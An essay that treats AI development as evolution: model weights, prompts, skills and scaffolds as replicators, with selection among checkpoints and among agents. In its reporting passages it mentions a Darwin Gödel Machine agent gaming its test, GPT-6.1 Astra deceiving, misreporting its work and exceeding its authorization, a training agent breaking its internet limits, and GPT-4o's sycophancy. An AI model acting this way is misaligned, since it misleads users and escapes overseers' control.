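In one respect the barrier in AI is stricter than in animals, because body cells mutate while a loaded copy of the weights normally does not change. But training on transcripts gets around the barrier, and developers' policies set out which conversations they may use for training.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated in March 2026) says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. The policy also covers individuals' use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or its API, though organizations can choose to share it.

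Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions from its consumer accounts if the user allows it. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, it keeps data for five years if the user allows training and 30 days if not. It does not train on "incognito" chats or use deleted conversations in future training. Anthropic presents this as a choice, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, points out that the default changed that year to allow training unless the user turns it off. Even if the user does so, Anthropic may still use conversations that its safety systems flag or that users report.

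These rules make the leak uneven. A company's coding agents may bring in a lot of revenue and so lead to many more copies of the weights. Yet by default nothing those agents write reaches OpenAI's training, while a single user who clicks thumbs down can send in a whole chat.

Training on transcripts also differs from inheritance as Lamarck described it, because the instance's own weights do not change and the developer decides what the next model should learn from the transcript. If the transcript shows the model flattering someone, the developer can use it as an example of what to avoid, so the successor may do the opposite of what the instance did. Conversations with one model can also help train a model that does not descend from the same weights, whereas Lamarck described traits passing from parents to their own offspring.

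Reinforcement learning can tighten the link between the success of instances and later weights. A model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Most of these attempts happen in practice environments, but a developer can also use scores from real users. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the rewards when training the overly agreeable GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. If a developer collected such scores continuously and released new weights every day, the success of each day's instances would directly shape the next day's weights.

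Memory files carry experience from one session to the next without changing the weights. Similarly, animals may reuse a burrow for generations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the burrow's features can pass down without involving DNA. An agent's notes cross the equivalent of Weismann's barrier and affect the weights only if a developer trains a model on them.

### How fast each kind of inheritance adapts

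Darwin used sterile insects as evidence against Lamarck. He wrote that however long the workers practiced a habit, it could not affect the fertile males and females, the only ones that leave descendants. This argument does not hold for AI, because developers can train successors on what instances did. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (November 2026), Lo and Zhao work out how much faster this might make adaptation.

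Their model is a large population whose members reproduce asexually. Each member chooses action *a* or action *b*. With probability *p*, the environment rewards *a*, and everyone who chose it has *m* offspring while the others have none. Otherwise it rewards *b* in the same way. A lineage's inherited behavior is the fraction *f* of its members that choose *a*, and the expected logarithm of its growth factor is

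log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. A lineage that always chose *a* would die out the first time the environment rewarded *b*, so it does best with a mix of the two. Lo and Zhao call the shortfall from the best possible growth "growth regret" and measure adaptation by how quickly it falls.

In their example, *p* changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One member in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. The others still have *f* = 0.4, so their lineage grows about 8 percent less per generation. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviors stay fixed, and the population improves only as the adapted lineage outgrows the other. Under Lamarckian evolution, the unadapted lineage also learns, closing 10 percent of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the improvement. Under agent-directed evolution, the unadapted lineage first generates one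 or more variants of its behavior, each of which closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An outside evaluator picks the best variant, and the lineage then learns as in the Lamarckian case.

| Kind of evolution | Counterpart in AI | Generations until 10% of regret remains | Generations until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Selection among existing models or agents | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Later models inherit learned improvements | 11 | 22 |
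| Agent-directed, one variant | Agents generate changes and keep the best | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, with a wider search | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the adapted lineage starts out so rare, a delay that learning avoids. The model leaves out mutation, so if no individual had the new behavior at the start, the population would never adapt.

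Lamarckian evolution is not always faster. In this example, its long-run rate is higher only if learning closes more than about 7.8 percent of the gap per generation. If learning closes 1 percent, the population needs 223 generations to reduce regret to 1 percent, which is longer than with no learning. This happens because learning makes the two lineages more alike, leaving less difference for selection to act on. A developer who trained each new model lightly on users' conversations could in principle have the same problem if the slight improvement kept customers from switching to a much better rival.

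These figures come from simulations of the model, not from observations of AI systems. The model assumes that learning always moves in the right direction, and it measures time in generations, which may differ greatly in length. Customers can switch models within a month, whereas a new training run may take much longer. If a Lamarckian generation lasted seven times as long as a Darwinian one, 22 Lamarckian generations would take as long as 154 Darwinian ones, and the Lamarckian advantage would be gone.

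The direction of learning matters most when agents direct the search. Suppose the evaluator mistakenly aims at 0.5 instead of 0.6. The agents soon settle at 0.5, and generating more variants only gets them there sooner. The adapted lineage still grows about 2 percent faster per generation, so selection eventually corrects the mistake, but by the paper's formulas this would take roughly 500 generations. Lo and Zhao mention an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving system, that got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect made-up tool use. Agents in that system rewrite their own program code, so it is an example of agent-directed evolution in scaffolds, not weights.

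### Worker bees or body cells?

| | Honeybee worker | Body cell of a mammal | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness to others of its kind | 0.75 with one father, less with several | 1, apart from mutations | 1 for traits set by the weights |
| Hereditary material | Its own copy | Its own copy | A loaded copy that it shares with others |
| Descendants in later generations | Sometimes sons | None, except in contagious cancers | None in ordinary use |
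| Way of working | Separately, for a common nest | Joined to other cells | Separately, usually without contact |
| Effect of its experience on heredity | None through its genes | None through its genes | A developer may train on the transcript |

Bees are a better comparison than body cells for how instances work. Each worker flies out on her own, and the colony survives if she doesn't return. Body cells are physically joined and depend on one another, unlike the conversations in a fleet. But a colony's workers also coordinate their efforts, and *Insect societies as divided organisms* (Strassmann and Queller, 2007) stresses how closely they cooperate toward the colony's success.

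In how they inherit, instances are clearly closer to body cells than to sterile workers. Worker bees still have ovaries, and in many species of bees, ants and wasps, workers can lay unfertilized eggs that develop into males. This creates a conflict over who produces the males, because a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to her brothers. Workers often stop each other from reproducing. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) surveyed 50 species and found that queens produced most of the males in the majority of them. Instances have no such conflict over their weights, because they all share one file that an ordinary instance can't copy. If an agent did copy its weights to an outside computer, it would resemble a contagious cancer more than a worker laying an egg.

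The queen is also a poor match for a checkpoint. She eats, flies and can be killed, so she is an interactor herself. A stored weight file does nothing until a server loads it, which makes it more like a germ cell. Since the comparison is meant to explain how weights pass from one generation to the next, body cells are a better match for instances overall than sterile workers are.

Both comparisons fail because a checkpoint produces neither instances nor successors. Providers start the instances, and developers decide separately whether to train a successor and which weights to start from. By contrast, a queen's eggs become both workers and new queens, and a fertilized egg gives rise to both the body and the next generation's germ cells. A worker bee's labor also feeds her own relatives, whereas the money that a fleet of instances earns may pay for a new model that a developer trains from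 scratch and that inherits none of their weights.

Whether instances are more like bees or body cells could also change with the technology. If a provider gave each user an adapter trained on that user's conversations, instances would share most of their weights but not all. A developer who merged the most successful adapters into the next checkpoint would favor some instances' weights over others', and the fleet would then have a kind of conflict that is common among bees but mostly absent among body cells.

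## What happens when selection falls on checkpoints before release?

A training run can save hundreds of checkpoints, and the developer usually releases one after comparing the candidates' test results. The performance of the test instances therefore determines which weight file spreads, and those instances have all ended before the public can use the model.

### How a developer chooses

The candidates may come from different points in a single run, because a model can get worse at one task while it trains on another. They may also come from separate runs that start with the same base model but use different example answers, rewards or random numbers.

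Programs sample answers from each candidate checkpoint and score them, for instance by running its code or checking whether it refuses to help make a weapon. These tests cost little, so the developer uses them first to eliminate most candidates. Human testers then examine the few remaining. Trials with real users come last because a bad model could harm the users. The developer then releases one checkpoint and stores or deletes the rest.

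OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company selects ChatGPT checkpoints before release. Engineers try many small adjustments to the training process, test each separately, and combine them in one updated model. Offline evaluations measure that model's math, coding, chat and personality on prepared questions. Experienced staff also do "vibe checks", spending a lot of time talking to the model. Safety evaluations can block a launch, though in 2025 they dealt mostly with harm that malicious users might do. Finally, a small number of users get the new model in an A/B test, which compares versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

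When engineers test a single adjustment, they may keep it and discard the model they tested it on. For example, a team adds new coding exercises to the training data, trains a trial model, and finds that it writes better code. The team then uses the exercises in the next update but doesn't reuse the trial model's weights.

### Judging an animal by its relatives

The marbling of an ox's beef is visible only after slaughter, when the animal can't breed. The cattle breeders Darwin described therefore bred from its relatives. Dairy breeders have a similar problem with bulls, which carry genes for milk yield but give no milk. They use progeny testing, in which they let a young bull father some daughters and keep breeding from him if those daughters produce plenty of milk.

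Developers can't tell how well a model performs by looking at its stored weight file, so they have to run instances of it and test them. These instances are interactors in Hull's sense because the test is their environment, and their results affect whether engineers copy the file to thousands of servers or leave it on a disk.

Potato breeding is a closer match than cattle breeding. A potato breeder may start with tens of thousands of genetically different seedlings and multiply the promising ones by replanting their tubers. The breeder can cook some of a plant's tubers and replant the others, which have the same genes. Similarly, a test instance uses the same weights that the developer will copy or shelve, whereas a bull's daughter has only half of his genes.

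| Case | What people test | What they breed from or copy | Relatedness between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef cattle | The slaughtered animal | Its family | 0.5 for parents and full siblings |
| Dairy bull | His daughters' milk | The bull | 0.5 |
| Potato | Cooked tubers | Other tubers of the same plant | 1, apart from mutations |
| Checkpoint | Test instances | The weight file | 1 |

### How often the better checkpoint wins

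Suppose that checkpoint A can solve 62 percent of all tasks of some kind and checkpoint B can solve 60 percent. The developer doesn't know this and gives each of them 500 tasks, drawn separately at random. A's score will vary with the luck of the draw, by a standard deviation of

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

B's score varies by about the same amount. The standard deviation of the difference between the scores is about 3.1 points, which is larger than the real gap of 2 points. A therefore comes out ahead only about 74 percent of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. More tasks make the comparison more reliable:

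| Tasks for each checkpoint | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 points | 61% |
| 500 | 3.1 points | 74% |
| 2,000 | 1.5 points | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 99.8% |

Testing both checkpoints on the same tasks also helps, because neither can then get an easier set by chance. If their results correlate at 0.5 across tasks, A scores higher than B on 500 shared tasks about 82 percent of the time.

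With many candidates, luck also inflates the winner's score. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true success rate of exactly 60 percent. After 500 tasks each, the top scorer will have solved about 64 percent on average, but it will average 60 percent on new tasks. A developer who copies the top scorer and drops the other 19 has chosen by chance alone. When chance changes a population in this way, biologists call it drift, not selection.

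Cattle breeders use a formula to estimate how much of the variation in test results reflects real differences between bulls. The share is *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of each bull's daughters tested and *k* depends on how much luck affects each result. If genes account for 30 percent of the variation in milk yield, *k* is about 12. The same formula works for checkpoints, with tasks in place of daughters. If the candidates' true pass rates are around 60 percent and typically differ from the average by 2 points, *k* is about 600. Testing a checkpoint on 500 tasks is then as informative as testing 10 of a bull's daughters, and 10,000 tasks are equivalent to 200 daughters.

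### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A large test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update it withdrew for flattering users describe an example of this.

OpenAI wanted the update to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other changes. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as a reward in reinforcement learning. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

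Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Two alleles can likewise be useful alone but harmful together, which geneticists call epistasis. Testing changes one at a time can't reveal such effects, and ten optional changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, too many for a developer to train and test.

When OpenAI tested the combined model, the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test seemed to show that users liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in this hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. None of the evaluations used in launch decisions measured sycophancy.

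The company therefore had to weigh good test results against a few people's impressions. It launched the update because of the positive signals from trial users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day.

The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model's behavior wasn't good enough. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

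OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A click records only a person's reaction to a single answer, so it misses the harm that a month of flattering answers may do to someone who enjoyed one.

A bigger user trial might have made the mistake more likely. If users preferred the flattering version in 52 percent of side-by-side comparisons, that version would win a trial of 500 comparisons about 81 percent of the time and a trial of 10,000 almost always.

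After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when A/B tests looked good. Later checkpoints would therefore face different criteria.

### A release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, because of problems of this kind. The model had been due in October. In internal tests it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization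 and on telling users about its work.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had nonetheless improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk that the model would take unauthorized actions. Cattle breeders face a similar trade-off, since decades of selection for milk yield made Holstein cows less fertile.

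OpenAI plans to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian news report based on The Wall Street Journal's. The base weights may therefore have many descendants even though Astra never reached the public.

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It isn't clear whether this model shares GPT-6.1's base. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of poor reporting, so holding that checkpoint back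 did not remove the problem. The new model may still report its work better than GPT-6.1 did, because the quoted comparison is only with GPT-6.

### Is this selection in the evolutionary sense?

Nearly everything a model can do comes from gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights during training. If θ stands for all the weights and *L* for the model's error on some examples, one step is

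θ′ = θ − η∇*L*(θ)

where ∇*L* is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Each step moves the weights the opposite way and overwrites the old values. The program doesn't make several variants and keep the best one. There is a single lineage, which changes as it goes, so Lewontin's condition that members of a population vary is not met.

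Choosing among saved checkpoints does involve rival variants, and the Price equation separates the two contributions. Suppose a base model solves 20 percent of tasks, and further training produces four checkpoints that solve 58, 60, 62 and 64 percent. Their average is 61 percent, so training has added 41 points. All of this is in the transmission term, which covers differences between an original and its copies. The developer then releases the best checkpoint and drops the others. The released file has a relative fitness of 4 and the rest have 0, so the covariance between fitness and pass rate is

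¼ × 4 × 64 − 61 = 3

Selection added 3 of the 44 points. The proportions would vary in practice, but a developer can only choose among the checkpoints that training has produced.

Reinforcement learning arguably contains selection of its own. The model writes different answers to a prompt, and training makes the better-rated kinds more common. If a simple learning rule multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by its reward and then rescales, the probabilities follow the replicator equation exactly. If 10 percent of answers are flattering and they earn 5 percent more reward than the others, their share grows to 58 percent after 52 rounds, just as the faster-growing model's share did after 52 weeks. A slight preference among users could therefore have a large effect on a model. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, because changing one weight affects many kinds of answer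 at once. The competitors are also kinds of answer within one set of weights, so this process doesn't make one weight file more common than another.

Some training methods select among weights directly. In population-based training, many runs proceed in parallel. Periodically, a program replaces the weights of the weakest runs with copies of the strongest runs' weights, slightly changes the training settings, and resumes training. Variation, copying and competition therefore all occur before anyone chooses a checkpoint for release.

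There is also a case against counting the ordinary choice among checkpoints, since it may happen only once per lineage. A single round of choice builds nothing new, as with the dark moths. Selection accumulates improvements only if the next candidates inherit them from the winner. But OpenAI describes its later training as starting from "a pre-trained base model". If each update goes back to the same base, the released checkpoint leaves no descendants.

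Improvements can still accumulate in the training recipe (the data, reward signals and settings). Engineers keep the parts that produced good models and use them again on the base model. Released checkpoints then resemble the sterile double-flowered stocks in Darwin's example, and the base model and recipe together resemble the seed that the grower saves.

Choosing among checkpoints should count as selection when test results drive the choice, because the candidates vary and how their instances behave determines which file people copy. Gradient descent alone should not count as selection. Whether the choice leads to evolution over many generations depends on what the next model inherits. If it inherits only the training recipe, the weights are still replicators, but they no longer pass on the improvements.

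### When the interactors are test instances

Weights are replicators and instances are interactors whenever selection happens, but deployed instances matter less when it happens before release. Suppose a checkpoint has two copies on disk when testing ends. If the developer releases it, servers might soon hold 5,000 loaded copies, and a later 20% rise in demand would add another 1,000. The results from the test instances determine whether there are two copies or 5,000, while use of the customers' instances changes the number by a fifth. Demand still influences the tests indirectly, because OpenAI uses its offline evaluations as a proxy for how useful a model will be to its users.

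A test instance is a good stand-in for deployed ones only if it behaves as they would, and a model that recognizes an evaluation may behave differently. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated.

Some faults also appear too late for the tests to catch. Biologists give a similar reason why natural selection is weak against diseases of later life. Huntington's disease, for example, usually begins after people have had children, so the gene has already passed to the next generation. A model's bad effect on people who talk to it for months can't influence a release decision based on a short trial. A developer can still withdraw a closed model, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o. Releasing an open model is more like having children, because the developer can't get the files back.

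Models can also affect the outside world before release. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not publicly named, played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. No customer had used the model, but its instances had acted on Hugging Face's systems, which presumably contributed to OpenAI's decision to deactivate it.

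Selection can begin during training. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI got around the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Any later checkpoints from that run could exist only if OpenAI restarted it.

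## Are system prompts, scaffolds and tools replicators in their own right?

When an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, not the weights. People copy and change system prompts, scaffolds and tools separately from the weight file. If some versions spread because agents do better with them, selection can act on those versions even when every agent runs the same model.

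### Who copies the parts

Researchers have counted copies of skill files more thoroughly than copies of the other parts. A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, such as reviewing code. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. A skill's main file begins with a name and a short description, and the agent loads the rest only when the description seems to fit the task.

For *GitSkills* (2026), Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues collected 3,797,117 of these main files in July 2026 from public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They found only 1,877,981 different texts, and the other 50.5 percent of the files were byte-for-byte copies. Developers mostly reuse a skill by copying its folder from one project to another.

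They also edit skills. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined 750,898 saved changes to 84,200 skills. Most changes made small additions or refinements, and few reorganized the whole text. Anyone who copies an edited skill also gets the edits, so the variation is heritable. The writer does not have to be human, since *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) found explicit signs of AI generation in at least 14.4 percent of the skills it examined.

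Copies of a skill can outlast the original. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that 21,800 skills listed on marketplaces were no longer in the projects the listings pointed to. But installing a skill copies its folder to the agent's file system, according to *@skills* (2026), so deleting the original doesn't delete the installed copies.

The other parts differ mainly in how well they survive a change of model:

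| Part | Who copies it | How exactly | How it varies | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Servers, into each context; developers, between products | Exactly | People or programs rewrite it | The text still runs but may suit the new model less well |
| Skill file | Developers and installation programs | Often byte for byte | Small additions and refinements | Usually still usable |
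| Agent template (a ready-made scaffold) | Developers starting a new agent | Exactly at first | New tools, steps and settings | Usually still usable, with a different benefit |
| Tool connector | Developers who install it | Exactly | New versions as the outside service changes | Usually unaffected |
| Adapter | Developers and serving software | Bit for bit | Further training, added noise or merging | Normally useless unless the new model is a close relative |

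A tool connector is a small program that links an agent to an outside service, such as a calendar. Many connectors follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, so the same connector can work with different companies' models. The service behind a connector often isn't a replicator, because many agents can use one search engine without anyone copying it.

Counting copies of a system prompt can also mislead. A server puts a copy into every conversation, but these copies are dead-end replicators. The germ-line replicator is the original text, which a developer may reuse in another product.

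### Genes outside the chromosome

Many bacteria carry plasmids, which are small rings of DNA separate from the main chromosome. A plasmid replicates inside the cell, and many kinds can also pass to a neighboring cell, sometimes of another species. Genes for antibiotic resistance often spread this way. Even if the first bacterium's descendants all die, the plasmid survives in the lineages it has already reached.

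A skill can move from an agent running one model to an agent running another, much as a plasmid can move between bacteria, and it can remain in use after the first model is retired. Plasmids differ in how many species they can live in. Adapters resemble plasmids restricted to one species and its close relatives, while tool connectors resemble those with a wide range of hosts.

Plasmids usually burden a cell, which uses energy to copy them and make their proteins. Prompts and skills take up space in the context, which costs money and uses computing time. But unlike a bacterium, which doesn't compare plasmids before taking one in, a developer can test two skills and keep the better one.

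### Linkage and hitchhiking

Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, which geneticists call linkage. A gene version with no benefit of its own can therefore become common because it sits near a useful one, an effect called hitchhiking. Similarly, a model's tendency to flatter can spread because it is in the same weight file as good coding ability. A prompt can also hitchhike on the weights it is used with, but the link is looser because users can change the prompt.

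Suppose that models A and B each run half of all agents. A's developer supplies a mediocre prompt as the default, and 90 percent of A's agents use it, compared with 10 percent of B's. Over the next month, the number of agents running on A increases by 20 percent and the number running on B decreases by 20 percent, for reasons unrelated to the prompt. The prompt's share of all agents rises from 50 to 58 percent.

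Even if the prompt lowers the growth factor of every agent using it by 2 percent, its share rises to 57.5 percent. If the prompt had been equally common with both models, the same reduction would have lowered its share to 49.5 percent.

Weights can hitchhike on a popular scaffold in the same way, for instance when a coding program uses one company's model by default. Skills may also favor particular weights. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* found that 25.4 percent of skills mention Claude, while 3.4 percent mention GPT-4 or OpenAI. If the skills that mention Claude work best with it, their spread helps Claude's weights spread too. But a skill can mention Claude without depending on it, and some mentions may refer to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, rather than the model.

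### When the better model depends on the prompt

In this invented example, the scores measure how well two sets of weights perform with two prompts:

| | Prompt P | Prompt Q | Average when half the users have P | Average when 80% have P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 70 | 60 | 65 | 68 |
| Weights B | 55 | 75 | 65 | 59 |

If P and Q are equally common with both models, A and B both average 65. Customers who look only at average results have no reason to prefer either model, so selection favors neither. If 80 percent of users have P, A averages 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68 and B averages 59. A now has a nine-point advantage, though neither weight file has changed.

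Linkage would also change the result. If A's users all had prompt P and B's users all had prompt Q, A would average 70 and B would average 75, and selection would favor B even if the two prompts were equally common overall.

The prompts' success depends in turn on the weights. P does better than Q on average only when A runs more than two thirds of agents. Once A passes that point and most users have P, each helps the other spread, and the population settles on A with P, which scores 70. B with Q would score 75, but a user has to change both the model and the prompt at once to get there, because changing only the model lowers the score to 55 and changing only the prompt lowers it to 60.

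*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) found that optimizing prompts changed how models ranked on chess puzzles. The study tested eight models and used six automatic methods to search for better prompts. With the original prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved 26.3 percent of the test puzzles, behind GPT-5.6 Luna at 31.7 percent and Muse Spark at 31.9 percent. With the best method for each model, Flash Lite rose to 33.9 percent and passed both.

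They then moved prompts unchanged between models. Of 49 transfers, 31 helped, 16 hurt and two made no difference, though many of the changes were small. The prompt that gave Flash Lite its largest gain lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. A prompt developed on Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models, raised the scores of all seven others by 0.18 to 3.10 points. The prompt that helps one model most can therefore be a poor candidate for spreading to others.

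*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reported worse transfer on a set of language reasoning questions, with accuracy falling by 1.4 percent on average when prompts were moved to a different model. A prompt may keep its text through a change of model and still lose the advantage that made people copy it.

### Prompts that evolve on fixed weights

The clearest way to test for selection on prompts is to hold the weights constant, as the program in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does. It runs a prompt on a few tasks and records the model's work and the errors. A language model then reads the record and rewrites the prompt. If the new version scores better than its parent on those tasks, it joins a pool of possible parents.

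The program draws the next parent from the prompts that score best on at least one task, favoring those that score best on more tasks. This keeps different strategies in the pool. On four sets of tasks, this method raised scores by an average of 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 when the program always bred from the prompt with the best overall score.

Across six sets of tasks, the evolved prompts raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.23 to 54.85. Reinforcement learning, which adjusted the model's weights instead, reached 48.91. It used 24,000 trial runs per set, while the prompt search used an average of 3,936. The prompt search did worse than reinforcement learning on one set of competition mathematics problems.

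Agrawal and colleagues also moved the prompts that had evolved on Qwen to a model with different weights, GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts raised its average score by 9.00 points, about three quarters of the 12.19-point gain from prompts that had evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied selection to an agent's whole scaffold. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The Darwin version tests its changes instead.

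The system began with one coding agent, which had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The weights of the language model behind it never changed. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined records of its test results, proposed a new feature, and wrote the feature into a copy of its code. The system then gave the new agent a coding test and added it to the archive if it still worked and could edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

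Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks agents to fix bugs in real Python projects, and Polyglot sets programming exercises in several languages. They also gave the best agent from the SWE-bench run two models it had not evolved with:

| Benchmark and model | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
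| SWE-bench, moved to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, moved to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The evolved agent could view selected lines of a file and replace short passages, whereas the first agent handled whole files. It also made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best. Two agents in the winning lineage scored lower than their parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, a bad change made later progress harder.

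The code is the replicator here, because most of it passes unchanged from parent to offspring, and any changes are inherited too. The interactor is the agent working on the test. All the agents in the SWE-bench run used the same weights, so the weights can't explain why one agent left more offspring than another.

The transfer results also partly match the invented table. o3-mini beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 4 points with the first agent's code, but Claude won by 26.5 points with the evolved code. A company choosing between the two models would therefore have chosen differently depending on its scaffold. Unlike in the case of P and Q, the evolved scaffold was better for both models, so neither model would give a company a reason to keep the old scaffold.

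In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects to treating this as evolution in the wild, because people set the benchmarks and so decided which agents would reproduce. That makes it selective breeding, but the code is still a replicator, like the genome of the Granny Smith apple.

People also wrote the rules for choosing parents, which the agents could not change. Later systems relax some of these limits. In Hyperagents, agents can also edit the procedure for making modifications (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, resembles progeny testing in that it considers an agent's whole line of descendants when guiding the search (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026).

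### Adapters that share a frozen base

Adapters contain learned weights, but they can evolve while the main weight file stays fixed. In *PopuLoRA*, Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) trained eight adapters on one frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Four teacher adapters wrote programming problems, four student adapters tried to solve them, and a program checked the answers. Teachers received a larger reward when their students failed more often, but none if every attempt failed, so impossible problems went unrewarded.

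Every ten training steps, the system replaced the lowest-ranked teacher and student with offspring of the highest-ranked ones. Some offspring were copies of one parent with small random changes to the adapter's weights. Others combined two parents, for example by taking each layer's part of the adapter from one or the other. The system then continued training the offspring.

After 200 steps, the adapters averaged 27.0 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition programming problems, while a single adapter that wrote and solved its own problems scored 17.3. On seven mathematics tests, the adapters averaged 38.2 and the single adapter averaged 34.1, although neither method had trained on mathematics directly. The single adapter had drifted toward easy problems that it could reliably solve.

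The contribution of selection among adapters is less clear. One teacher and one student, with no population to select from, beat the single adapter on most tests. Creus Castanyer and colleagues say that separating the roles was the main cause of the improvement, and that new behavior still came from gradient updates. But the adapters were replicators under selection, because replacement let some leave descendants while others left none. The experiment tried them on only one base model.

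### Partners and passengers

Two replicators tend to form a stable partnership when each does better with the other and both are passed on by the same route. Whatever increases one's copies then also increases the other's. In 1988 the biologists Judith Bouma and Richard Lenski reported an example in bacteria. A plasmid slowed its host's growth at first, but after 500 generations together the bacteria grew better with it than without it, even when no antibiotic made its resistance genes useful.

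A company may create a similar partnership by developing a prompt and a model together and always selling them as one product. If people always copied the two together, George Williams's rule would count them as a single replicator. In practice, a customer can usually replace the prompt, and the company can move it to a new model. Keeping the old weights in service then does nothing to help the prompt get copied.

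Conflict becomes more likely when a part can spread without its current partners. Suppose a skill slows agents down, so 4 percent of the agents carrying it go out of use each month. Meanwhile, developers copy the skill to new agents, adding 10 percent a month to the number carrying it. That number grows by 6 percent a month even though the skill harms the agents. If developers could get the skill only by copying a whole agent, the number would shrink by 4 percent a month.

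A skill's description could produce such a conflict. *@skills* measured descriptions at 50 to 280 tokens each, and they stay permanently in the system prompt. A hundred installed skills would add 5,000 to 28,000 tokens to the context before the agent began a task. A longer description that matches more tasks might get its skill loaded more often, but it would leave less room for everything else. Developers can prevent this by deleting skills that aren't useful enough to justify the context they take up, and Huang and colleagues found that developers often remove duplicated instructions.

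The people who choose the parts may also want different things. In a passage Boudry quotes, the biologist Viktor Müller and his colleagues note that many users and competitors can shape agents built from shared templates. A template could spread among users who value speed even if the model's provider prefers more cautious agents.

### Is a prompt just part of the environment?

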